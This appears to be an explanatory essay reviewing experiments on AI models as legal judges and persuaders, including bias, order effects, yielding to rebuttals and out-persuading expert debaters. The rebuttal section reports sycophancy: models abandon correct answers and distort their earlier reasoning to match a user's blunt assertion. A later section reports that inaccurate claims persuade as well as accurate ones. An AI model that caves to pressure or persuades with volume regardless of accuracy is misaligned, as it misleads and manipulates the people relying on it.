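The table shows five judges at lower and higher reasoning levels. Every judge had instructions to think step by step, so even the lower level includes some reasoning. The last two columns come from a separate test in which the judge first decided the case without seeing any arguments, then saw only an argument for the side it had decided against.

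| Judge | Favoured advocate wins, less reasoning | Favoured advocate wins, more reasoning | Decision reversed by one-sided argument, less reasoning | Decision reversed by one-sided argument, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 62.2% | 60.8% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.8% | 60.3% | 18% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.5% | 67.0% | 29% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.2% | 69.5% | 81% | 93% |
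| GPT-5-nano | 58.9% | 63.5% | 82% | 70% |

When the judges saw both sides, more reasoning usually made the large commercial models slightly less persuadable and several other models more persuadable. Only one of these differences was statistically significant.

Being more persuadable isn't necessarily a fault, because a judge has to recognize the stronger of two arguments before that argument can persuade it. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning looked like one of the most independent judges, but swapping the order of the parties changed its decision in 58% of trials, compared with 50% for a coin toss. More reasoning lowered this to 31%, and seems to have made its decisions depend less on order and more on the arguments. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed their decisions much less often when the order was swapped, and more reasoning didn't lower their rates further.

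Suttle and Lillis noticed that the judges' choice of winner occasionally seemed to contradict the reasoning they had just written.

### Did the better arguments win?

To compare the AI judges' preferences with expert opinion, Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to read 180 pairs of arguments and say which argument in each was more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 first among the four advocates, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o least persuasive, but neither graduate put it last. One clearly ranked Gemini 3 Pro lowest, while the other saw little difference among the bottom three.

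The AI judges may therefore respond to something the graduates didn't value. But the graduates are a weak standard, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, when chance would produce about 90. They were also predicting what would persuade a judge, so their choices may not show which arguments they thought were legally better.

Another test gives some evidence that legal substance mattered. The researchers had an advocate model argue against itself and gave one side a summary of the arguments from the real case. That side won most decisions in all eight match-ups, with shares from 51% to 68%. The number of separate arguments also seemed to affect some judges. All four Qwen set-ups favoured the side that made more, but Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer.

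### Yielding to a rebuttal

It is easier to tell whether a model should have changed its mind when the question has a right answer. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about subjects such as medicine, logic and common sense. After a model answered, they challenged it with a conflicting answer from another model. They chose these rebuttals so that exactly one of the two answers was right.

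| Form of the rebuttal | Yielded when first right | Yielded when first wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The other answer alone | 16% | 32% |
| The answer with half its reasoning removed | 34% | 52% |
| The answer with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| A blunt statement such as "The answer should be C" | 76% | 93% |

Models were more likely to accept a rebuttal, whether right or wrong, when it included more detailed reasoning. The detail still helped overall, because the models gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. A model that started out right on half the questions would end up right on about 58% after seeing only the other answer, and about 61% after also seeing the full reasoning behind it. This calculation assumes that every wrong answer gets a correct rebuttal, which wouldn't happen for an editor whose colleagues share the same bad taste.

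The blunt statement was the most persuasive, although it gave no reasons. It would leave the model right on about 59% of questions, compared with about 62% for the most accurate method, which was to show a model both answers side by side and ask it to choose. Kim and Khashabi attribute the difference to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Models that gave in seldom apologized, but they distorted or abandoned their original reasoning to fit the rebuttal.

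Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar weakness in the legal experiment. With its larger thinking budget, it reversed its decision in 11% of trials when given only the opposing argument, and in 55% when the conversation also included its earlier decision. GPT-5.1, by contrast, was less likely to reverse its decision when the conversation included it.

Kim and Khashabi tested no models trained to reason at length. They varied how much reasoning the model read, so their experiment can't show whether thinking longer would have helped the model resist a bad rebuttal.

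### Persuading people

A model can be persuasive without being good at predicting what will persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. Members of the public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a debater or an AI model.

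People who talked to a debater moved 8.3 points further towards the debater's position than people who had chatted about something non-political. The AI models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, professional fundraisers and Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence on average and Claude by 21.3 pence.

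Long reasoning probably had little to do with the models' success, because they replied in under a second. Their messages averaged 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. But Hackenburg and colleagues didn't compare the same model with reasoning on and off, so they can't rule out some contribution. Suttle and Lillis cite a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found reasoning models more persuasive, but that study was about AI systems persuading one another.

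The experiments did not test training on outcomes either. The researchers used existing models, but they based their instructions on evidence about outcomes. They told the models to provide a lot of information because an earlier experiment had found that strategy best at changing attitudes.

The models' main advantage seems to have been how much they could say. When the researchers limited the models to about the debaters' message length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had returned after extra coaching. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's attitudes moved. This may explain how models can persuade so well when other models are so poor at predicting what persuades, since a persuader who can make 37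 claims doesn't need to know in advance which one will work.

### What measured outcomes add

Training on known outcomes can correct the weight a judge gives each consideration, even when its reasoning stays the same. Labruna and colleagues trained a small neural network to combine each reply's six strategy scores, using 2,746 other pairs labeled with the winning reply. The written analyses didn't change. For o3, accuracy rose from 60.6% with a simple average to 64.5% with the learned combination, a statistically significant gain. The other four models gained between 0.6 and 2.4 points, which could be chance. In the earlier example of the two essays, this would be like showing the judge enough correct verdicts for it to learn that originality should have a weight of 0.7.

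Outcomes can also contradict a plausible theory. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in attitude, though someone thinking carefully about persuasion might expect false claims to damage a speaker's credibility. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

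Knowing the outcomes isn't always enough to improve. 43 debaters got about eight hours of extra coaching with a tool that showed how far each of their conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have said instead. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but were only about one point more persuasive, which could be chance. They may have learned what worked but been unable to type it fast enough.

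The choice of outcome matters too. In a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later, the AI models' effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Training a model on attitudes measured straight after a conversation could therefore favour arguments whose effects soon fade. It would also do little to reward accuracy if false claims persuade people as well as true ones.

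An editor could similarly record how many readers finish each story and use the figures to predict which new stories will succeed. That would correct mistaken beliefs about the magazine's readers. But if the readers love ornate prose as much as the editor does, the figures will only make the editor more confident in buying it.
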